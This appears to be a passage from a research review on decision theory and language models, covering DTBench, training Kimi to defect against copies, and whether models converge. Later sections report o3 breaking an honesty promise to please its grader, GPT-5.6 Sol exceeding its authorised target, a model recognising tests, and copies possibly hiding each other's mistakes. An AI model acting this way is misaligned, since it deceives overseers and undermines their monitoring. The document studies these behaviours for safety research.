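The same disagreement arises in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
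| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent defects. But if the copy is certain to make the same choice, cooperating is evidence that the agent will get 1 point and defecting is evidence that it will get 0, so an EDT agent cooperates. Douglas Hofstadter argued similarly that players who know they reason identically should expect to choose identically, and should therefore pick the shared choice that is best for them. He called this *superrationality*.

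Coherence does not determine whether an agent should follow CDT or EDT. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent and an EDT agent can agree that box B is 99 per cent likely to be full if the player takes only that box, and that taking it has no effect on the contents. Dutch-book arguments do not determine which probabilities an agent should use to weight the outcomes of an act. Neither do von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which start from lotteries whose probabilities are already given.

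### How FDT differs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT) in 2017. An FDT agent evaluates each act by what would follow if its decision procedure produced that act. The predictor's forecast and a copy's choice both depend on that procedure, so the agent takes one box and cooperates with its copy. In *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which is closely related, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in.

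In a problem called XOR blackmail, EDT recommends paying the blackmailer and FDT recommends refusing. Suppose a perfect predictor knows whether a company faces a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The predictor sends the company a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal and the company will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays $100 million to avoid learning of a $150 million loss.

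But an FDT agent refuses, because a policy of paying adds to its losses without making a scandal less likely. If the chance of a scandal is 10 per cent, a company that would refuse loses $15 million on average. A company that would pay loses the same $15 million to scandals, plus an average of $90 million in payments, because it gets a letter whenever there is no scandal.

FDT also gives an awkward recommendation when the player in Newcomb's problem can see that box B contains the million. It still recommends taking only box B, because if it recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have left box B empty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises this reasoning for treating the money in plain view as irrelevant.

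| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem with the million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

### What models say they would do

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) tests language models on problems like these. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers; for example, some ask what CDT recommends in a given scenario. Guessing would get 40 per cent of these 407 right. The other 130 ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, and have no correct answers.

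Capable models understand the theories well. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the capability questions right.

In 2026 the benchmark's creators compared these scores with models' attitudes. The correlation between capability and a preference against CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, about 0.5 among OpenAI's, and 0.8 across all the models tested. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowered the overall figure only to 0.78. But for Anthropic's flagship models the correlation with release date was also 0.97, so anything else that changed steadily from release to release could explain the trend equally well.

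Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same link between capability and agreement with EDT. It also reports that the company's models agreed with EDT more often when given more computing time for reasoning.

These results mostly show a preference against CDT, because EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose the FDT answer in 10. In one of these, a case of XOR blackmail, it refused to pay. This suggests that Mythos 5 is closer to FDT than to EDT, although the sample is small and no expert had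 checked what FDT recommends on each question.

Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, shows no such pattern in its departures from EDT. After setting aside some questions that test other things, such as agreement with particular arguments, Cooper examined 17 on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so a preference for FDT can't explain the departure. The theories are also hard to tell apart. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the DTBench team writes that they know of no case in which FDT and an updateless version of EDT clearly disagree.

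### Better reasoning

The simplest explanation for the trend is that better reasoners see what is wrong with causal decision theory. But the trend could also appear if every model had the same preference and weak models misread more of the questions. Suppose all models favour one-boxing, and a weak model misreads 40 per cent of the scenarios and picks between the two answers at random in those cases. It will give the one-boxing answer 80 per cent of the time, while a model that misreads nothing will give it every time.

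The benchmark pairs attitude questions with capability questions about the same scenario, which makes it possible to test whether models' attitudes come from misreading the scenario. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude after controlling for its score on the paired capability questions. Misreading is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though a multiple-choice score is a rough measure of understanding.

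Even so, the trend is weak evidence that CDT is mistaken. Many philosophers understand Newcomb's problem well and still take both boxes. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 39 per cent favoured taking both, making it the most common answer. The trend is also weaker in OpenAI's models than in Anthropic's. If better reasoning alone were responsible, one would expect it to be about as strong in both, although differences in which models each company released could explain some of the gap.

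### Reading, copying and deference

Models may also have picked up their attitudes from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI where FDT is popular. In a 2013 survey of its users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* said a model's answers agreed with the forum's consensus, which would be natural if the forum was in its training data.

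The theory a model names is better evidence of where its preference came from than its choice of box. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. When the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 rejected CDT, it also mostly favoured FDT or UDT over EDT. A model that had worked out for itself why one-boxing pays more could just as well have called its view EDT, which is older and has more academic literature. The preference for FDT by name therefore suggests that the models learned it from text on LessWrong or by writers close to it.

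In its answer about XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, wrote that they argue for refusing, and added, "The expected answer: No." Recall can't fully explain the trend, since most of DTBench's questions are original. But a model could learn a general position from its training data and apply it to new cases, and a more capable model would do this more reliably. Training data and better reasoning could therefore both contribute to the trend.

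Copying between developers could spread the same attitudes to decision theory. If Anthropic's models learned them from LessWrong and other companies trained on Claude's outputs, models from several companies would reject CDT. The small drop from 0.8 to 0.78 doesn't rule this out, because models that had copied Claude would show the trend too. A better test would check whether models that share Claude's optional habits, such as its choice of tools, also share these attitudes. No such comparison seems to exist yet.

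Deference to experts affects at least some answers. In an informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the default way, but one box when told to ignore philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. Since philosophers lean toward two-boxing, deferring to them would hide a preference against CDT instead of causing one. The model might also defer to what it thinks Anthropic wants, which this prompt did not test. The result also shows that a model can name FDT as the best theory without always acting on it, since this one took both boxes under the default wording.

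### What trial and error rewards

If reading pushes models away from CDT, reinforcement learning may push them toward it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that keep an estimate of the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that knows how often the learner takes one box. If that frequency is p, the average rewards are

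One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes always earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner shifts toward it. As it does, the predictor fills its box less often. If the learner takes one box with probability p, its average reward is 5 + 5p, which falls from 10 when it always takes one box to 5 when it always takes both.

Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that each action it uses earns the most possible given that the learner follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because anyone known to do so would gain by taking both just once. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same policy, the only ratifiable policy is to defect. A learner of this kind therefore ends up behaving like a CDT agent without having considered decision theory.

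The result assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early on could keep one-boxing. The learner also comes to one-box if the predictor foresees each individual choice with fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. One-boxing then earns more on average, and the learner discovers this by trial and error.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted the choice. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action it rates highest can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. Learners that estimate the value of whole policies avoid these difficulties. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*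 (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' work as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly.

### Training Kimi to defect

The Kimi study tested whether such training also changes a language model's views about decision theory. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In one of them, two market stalls must each decide whether to keep their prices or cut them, and the other vendor is another instance of the same model with the same instructions. The training repeated four steps:

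1. Kimi answered each prompt 16 times.
2. The researchers graded each answer by the points it would earn, on average, against the other 15.
3. They subtracted the group's average grade.
4. They made answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each of these meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is

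(11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47.

Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, so its grade is

(12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60.

Answers that defect score above the group's average of 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. In any group that contains both kinds of answer, those that defect score 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than those that cooperate. The average grade always equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls from 0.75 toward zero as training succeeds.

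This happens because the grading compares two actions against the same opponents, just as a CDT agent treats its copy's choice as fixed. If the grading had instead matched each answer with an identical one, cooperators would have earned 1 and defectors 0, and training would have favoured cooperation.

At the first training step, Kimi reasoned at length about the market stalls and kept its price because its copy would do the same. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Kimi also said 18 times out of 20 that it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, which it had never said before training. Yet it never said that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, so its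 new view depended on how the question was worded.

The experiment shows that practice in one kind of game can change a model's answers to abstract philosophical questions. It is much weaker evidence about models in use, because the researchers trained only one model and chose a simple design that would show the effect with few resources. On net, about two-thirds of the answers that had agreed only with EDT stayed the same. The researchers expect the pressure toward CDT to be weaker and less regular in more general settings, and think other training might easily override it. Since newer models have moved away from CDT, either their training contains little pressure of this kind or something else outweighs it.

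Oesterheld (2019) argues that when an agent tries to maximise a score from an overseer, which may be a person or a program, both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's can influence the agent's behaviour. Suppose a grader who favours EDT marks written answers to Newcomb's problem. Even a CDT agent that maximises its marks will recommend taking one box, because its answer causes the mark. Post-training that rewards discussion of decision theory could therefore teach a model its graders' opinions, while training on games rewards whatever wins points.

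### Would a CDT agent stay one?

Another argument is that a capable CDT agent would stop following CDT. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself, and learns that a predictor will examine it tomorrow and offer it the two boxes next week. Rewriting itself today to take only box B would cause the predictor to expect that choice and fill the box. By CDT's own standard, the change is worth about $990,000, compared with $11,000 for remaining a two-boxer. Similarly, a CDT agent that expects someone to copy it would commit both future copies to cooperating with each other.

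This is a reason to expect some convergence, but only for predictions and copies made after the agent rewrites itself. If the predictor examined the agent yesterday, nothing the agent does today can affect what is in the box, so it has no causal reason to give up the extra $1,000. The rewritten agent would therefore take one box if the predictor examines it tomorrow, but both boxes if the predictor examined it yesterday. An FDT agent would take one box in either case. Two CDT agents that rewrote themselves on different days could also treat the same predictor differently.

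EDT agents also have a reason to change. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent can calculate that a policy of refusing blackmail loses $15 million on average and one of paying loses $105 million, so it would commit to refusing. All these arguments assume that the agent foresees such problems, can reliably bind itself and faces a predictor that will notice the commitment. We can infer little from them about a language model that cannot change its own weights.

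### Telling models how similar they are

Agents rarely meet exact copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models act when the other agent is only partly similar to them. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The prompt stated how similarly the two agents reason about strategic problems, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and included a reminder that both were trying to maximise their own points. Each model played ten times at each similarity level.

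| Models | Response as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0 per cent, always cooperate at 100 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates up to 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

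Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The six models in the first row switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. Suppose a model treats a similarity of s as the chance that the other agent makes the same choice. If it expects a dissimilar agent to defect, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so it should cooperate when s is above 50 per cent. If it expects a dissimilar agent to make the opposite choice, defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The models' written reasoning contained both assumptions, though the first was more common.

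Most of the cooperation seems to come from self-interest. As similarity rose, superrational arguments appeared in up to 96 per cent of a model's reasoning, while appeals to the players' combined welfare were mostly absent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as a CDT agent would. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate nearly every time at similarities of only 10 to 30 per cent when Kundu and colleagues increased the benefit that cooperation gives the other player. An EDT agent would also start cooperating at lower similarities.

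However, the models did not check carefully whether the similarity score was meaningful. When Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test the score came from, their behaviour hardly depended on whether the test concerned moral dilemmas, personality or difficult academic questions. In this experiment, Claude's cooperation no longer fell sharply at high similarity, so the fall in the first experiment may have depended on the wording.

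Two of the supposed tests compared random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how another agent will choose. An EDT agent would ignore the resulting score, but Gemini and Claude responded to it. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified it as noise, yet they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent.

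## What can convergence tell us about the behaviour of advanced AI?

Most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' games cooperated when told that the other agent reasoned as they did. If future systems do the same, a company that uses one copy of a model to review another copy's work might miss some mistakes. When hiding a mistake serves both copies' goals, the reviewer might let it pass even if the two never communicate. But a reviewer whose goal is for mistakes to be reported has no reason to stay quiet, whatever its decision rule. Predicting the copies' behaviour would therefore require knowing their goals as well as their decision rule.

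### What each kind of agreement would predict

Coherence would allow the most detailed predictions. Anyone who knew a coherent agent's beliefs, utility function and decision rule could calculate its choice even in a situation it had never faced. In practice, forecasters mostly see actions, and these don't reveal beliefs and goals separately. An agent that opens a sluice gate beside a field may want the field flooded and believe that opening the gate will flood it, or it may want the field dry and believe that this will drain it.

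Shared errors would tell a forecaster that a question that misled one model will probably mislead others, and that models add little by checking one another. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of mistakes independently, both miss only 1 per cent. With an error correlation of 0.4, roughly the level among leading models on RewardBench, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.046,

or 4.6 per cent. The second reviewer then catches about half of what the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths.

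Shared representations would help findings about one model's internals carry over to another. Researchers who found the pattern of activity that accompanies lying in one model could look for its counterpart in the next, instead of starting again. But agreement about which items are close together may not be enough, because a probe has to place a boundary precisely. The probes that Usama and Chang moved between models did barely better than chance.

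Training methods that correct one model's behaviour can also work on other models, even if nobody compares the models' internals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, had less success across model families when they repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewards truthfulness and similar traits in realistic scenarios. The training worked on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B but had much weaker effects on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough to improve those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

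### The same beliefs and opposite goals

Suppose two agents, one working for a rice grower and one for a wheat grower, each have to decide whether to open or shut a field's sluice gate. Both believe the field will flood with probability 0.9 if the gate is open and 0.1 if it is shut. The rice agent gives a flooded field a utility of 1 and a dry one 0, and the wheat agent does the reverse.

| Action | Expected utility for the rice agent | Expected utility for the wheat agent |
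|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Keep it shut | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The agents agree on every fact and make opposite choices, which is possible whatever beliefs they share. If one agent has the utility function u and another has the same beliefs but the utility function −u, each act's expected utility for the second agent is the negative of its expected utility for the first, so they rank all the acts in opposite orders. Shared data brought Ana's and Ben's forecasts for the bent coin together because evidence changes beliefs, but it does not change utilities. The convergence of models' utilities that Mazeika and colleagues reported therefore needs an explanation other than shared knowledge, such as similar post-training.

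Agents with different goals may still want some of the same means. Steve Omohundro, who argued that self-improving AI would maximise expected utility, also argued that agents with very different goals would seek resources and protect themselves. The rice agent and the wheat agent would both pay to repair a broken gate. A forecaster who knew neither goal could predict the repair, but not what either agent would do with the gate afterwards. Wanting the same means can also bring agents into conflict, as when both want to control the gate.

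### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is one reason to hope that shared knowledge will help with goals. The hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, a small amount of information is enough to predict the system's effects elsewhere, that these summaries roughly match human concepts, and that many kinds of mind will discover them.

Part of the case is mathematical. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two long batches of tosses of the bent coin. Once you know the coin's bias, seeing one batch doesn't help you predict the other. You can also estimate the bias closely from either batch alone. Wentworth calls a summary with both these properties a *natural latent*.

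Suppose Ana has one natural latent and Ben has another, and they make the same predictions about the tosses. Ben can work out his summary from either batch. If Ana's summary left Ben's undetermined, each batch would still carry information about Ben's summary, and therefore about the other batch. But Ana's summary makes the batches independent, so it must determine Ben's. The same argument works in reverse, so each can translate the other's summary into their own. With real data, both properties hold only approximately, so the translation is approximate too.

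Critics accept the theorem but doubt that most important concepts meet its conditions. Some of the clearest examples of features shared by different networks are simple, such as edge detectors, which are close to the best possible way to encode small image patches. A concept such as "tree" may depend more on the training data. Those data also come from human instruments and reflect human interests, so networks may be converging on the world as people record it. Concepts that work well in one domain can also fail in another. Newton's concept of mass closely agrees with Einstein's at low speeds, but the two are different quantities.

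The objection about human data matters less for forecasting the next few generations of AI, since developers will probably train these on human data too. Goals are a bigger difficulty, because a network can understand what people want without trying to help them get it. Supporters of the hypothesis hope that a capable network will contain a concept of human values because this helps it predict people. Developers would then need only to find the concept and make the network act on it. But a con artist also understands what other people want, and the rice agent could know exactly what the wheat grower hopes for and still open the gate.

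### Does training select the same dispositions?

Goals could still converge if training favoured the same ones in every capable model. Biologists use the *Price equation* to calculate how fast a trait spreads in a population, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. Let z be 1 if an answer shows a certain trait and 0 otherwise, and let w be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The trait's share of all answers then changes by

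Cov(w, z) / (average of w),

where Cov is the covariance. Suppose a model thinks about how it will be graded in 20 per cent of its answers. Those answers succeed 60 per cent of the time and the rest succeed 50 per cent of the time. If each step raises the weight of successful answers by a tenth, w averages 1.06 for answers with the trait and 1.05 for the others. The trait's share rises by only 0.15 percentage points in the first step. If the success rates don't change, it reaches 39 per cent after 100 steps and 81 per cent after 300. As in Bayes' rule, each step multiplies the trait's odds by a ratio, here 1.06/1.05.

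A trait can spread even if the reward does not depend on it. In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of each action, but a separate trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it would have been. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that what a model tries during training determines which motivations the reward can strengthen.

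Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general mathematical account of these pressures. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is working out what the grader will reward, which can help with coding, mathematics and customer service.

An invented example shows why variety matters. Suppose a model has 100 rounds of practice, and each round multiplies the weight of any strategy that helped by 1.1. Each environment has its own trick, which helps only there and starts with a weight of 1. A general strategy helps in every environment but starts with a weight of 0.001.

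| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each local trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13,781 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 117 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 13.8 |

With four or more environments, the general strategy wins in all of them. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires increasing the variety by about the same factor.

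However, this argument does not apply only to reward-seeking. Doing what developers intend also works wherever the grader is accurate, and earns less reward only where a reward-seeker can exploit the grader's mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally. It also notes that developers can help intended motivations compete, for instance with *inoculation prompting*, which means asking during training for the behaviour that the grader will reward. The selection argument therefore predicts that models trained on varied tasks will share broad, portable strategies, but not which ones.

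### Whose preferences does a model follow?

A model that follows its grader's preferences and one that follows its users' preferences behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about those preferences. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows its grader, each copy will use the style its own documents attribute to the grader more than the other copy does. If it follows users, the difference will be reversed.

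To check the method, the researchers built three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions generally followed the grader's preferences more. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

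In another test, a model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete its task. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more varied tasks may not remove such a disposition, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score as well as a model with the intended goals.

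It is unclear how common this is. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The o3 result comes from a single run, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, so it is too early to assume that all models acquire it.

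Even if they did, this would help forecasters mainly in situations with a grader. Someone who knew what a reward-seeker thought its grader wanted could predict its behaviour quite well. That knowledge would be of little use if there were no grader, or if the grader no longer affected anything the model cared about.

Training can also produce very different dispositions when the reward leaves them open. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model grade its own answers, mostly to questions about itself and moral dilemmas. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some produced a model that claimed human feelings, while others produced a party loyalist or a model that wrote hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project, and few developers would let a model set its own reward. But it suggests that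 chance can determine the dispositions that a reward leaves open.

### What the previous model did not show

Successive models from one company should be among the easiest to predict from each other, since they probably share much of their data, methods and staff. But behaviour can change a lot even within a single training run. Tests of the earlier version of o3 would have been little help in predicting how strongly the later version's honesty would depend on what it believed the grader rewarded.

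Behaviour can also improve sharply from one model to the next. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports that, without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, while Astra never did. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Astra often recognises tests. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra much less informative.

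These two cases suggest that a shared developer, or even a shared training run, does not guarantee similar conduct, though two cases from one company don't establish how often such forecasts fail. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) had already argued that tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do, and that researchers should instead study how training trends shape behaviour.

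### Systematic or random failures

A forecaster would also like to know whether capable models will fail in the same way each time. If the right answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16. So does a model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time. But the first model's error is entirely systematic, while the second is right on average and its error is entirely random. In general,

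average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how much its answers vary around that average.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of models' error that comes from variance, with similar formulas adapted to each task. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on tasks such as science questions, software repairs and safety tests, usually running each model at least 30 times per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that models reasoned about for longer.

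Models usually reason longer on harder questions, but difficulty does not fully explain why their errors are more random when they do. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, a larger share of the error in the longer attempts was random, although accuracy was similar. Yet a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for all but one model. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of reasoning that has become erratic.

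The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. In the Qwen3 family, random error made up a smaller share of total error in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The random share can rise even when a model behaves less randomly overall. Suppose a larger model cuts squared bias from 12 to 1 and variance, the random part of the error, from 4 to 2. Total error falls from 16 to 3, but the random share rises from 25 to 67 per cent.

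Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems reasonable for tasks like theirs, where they believe training rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that systematic error could dominate where training rewarded the wrong thing. For example, the later version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded doing so.

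Whether failures come from bias or variance also affects what people can do about them. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment often can't start again.

### Ideal agents or training histories?

Some people expect theories of rational choice to predict the behaviour of advanced AI better than that of current models. A spectator can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting any of its moves, because the program is good at achieving a known goal. On this view, contradictions harm an agent's performance more as its tasks get longer. Proponents expect that developers will train the contradictions away, or that agents able to modify themselves will remove them, and that accidents of training will affect behaviour less.

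Others expect the details of training to keep determining how advanced AI behaves. The spectator knows the chess program's goal because its programmers chose it, whereas a language model's goals come from training that nobody fully understands. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions in particular contexts and that gain or lose influence during training. A robot might pick up rubbish whenever it sees some without having a general goal of keeping the room clean. To predict what it will do in a new building, one would look at what training rewarded in similar places.

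The two approaches can be combined. Ideal-agent models are more useful for predicting how well a system will pursue a goal, and training histories are more useful for predicting which goal it will pursue, if it has a stable one. Reasoning models' choices between simple gambles were already close to those of an ideal agent. But rational choice theory would not have predicted that the later version of o3 would follow its grader's preferences more closely than the earlier one did.

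The views do make different predictions about how models will behave in unfamiliar situations as they become more capable. If the pressure toward ideal agency is strong, each model should increasingly act as though it had a single goal in all such situations, even if that goal differs between models. If training details dominate, a model's apparent goal should keep changing with the context. Developers could test this by repeating the post-training of a capable base model several times and comparing the resulting models on unfamiliar tasks, much as McCoy and colleagues did with their hundred copies of BERT.
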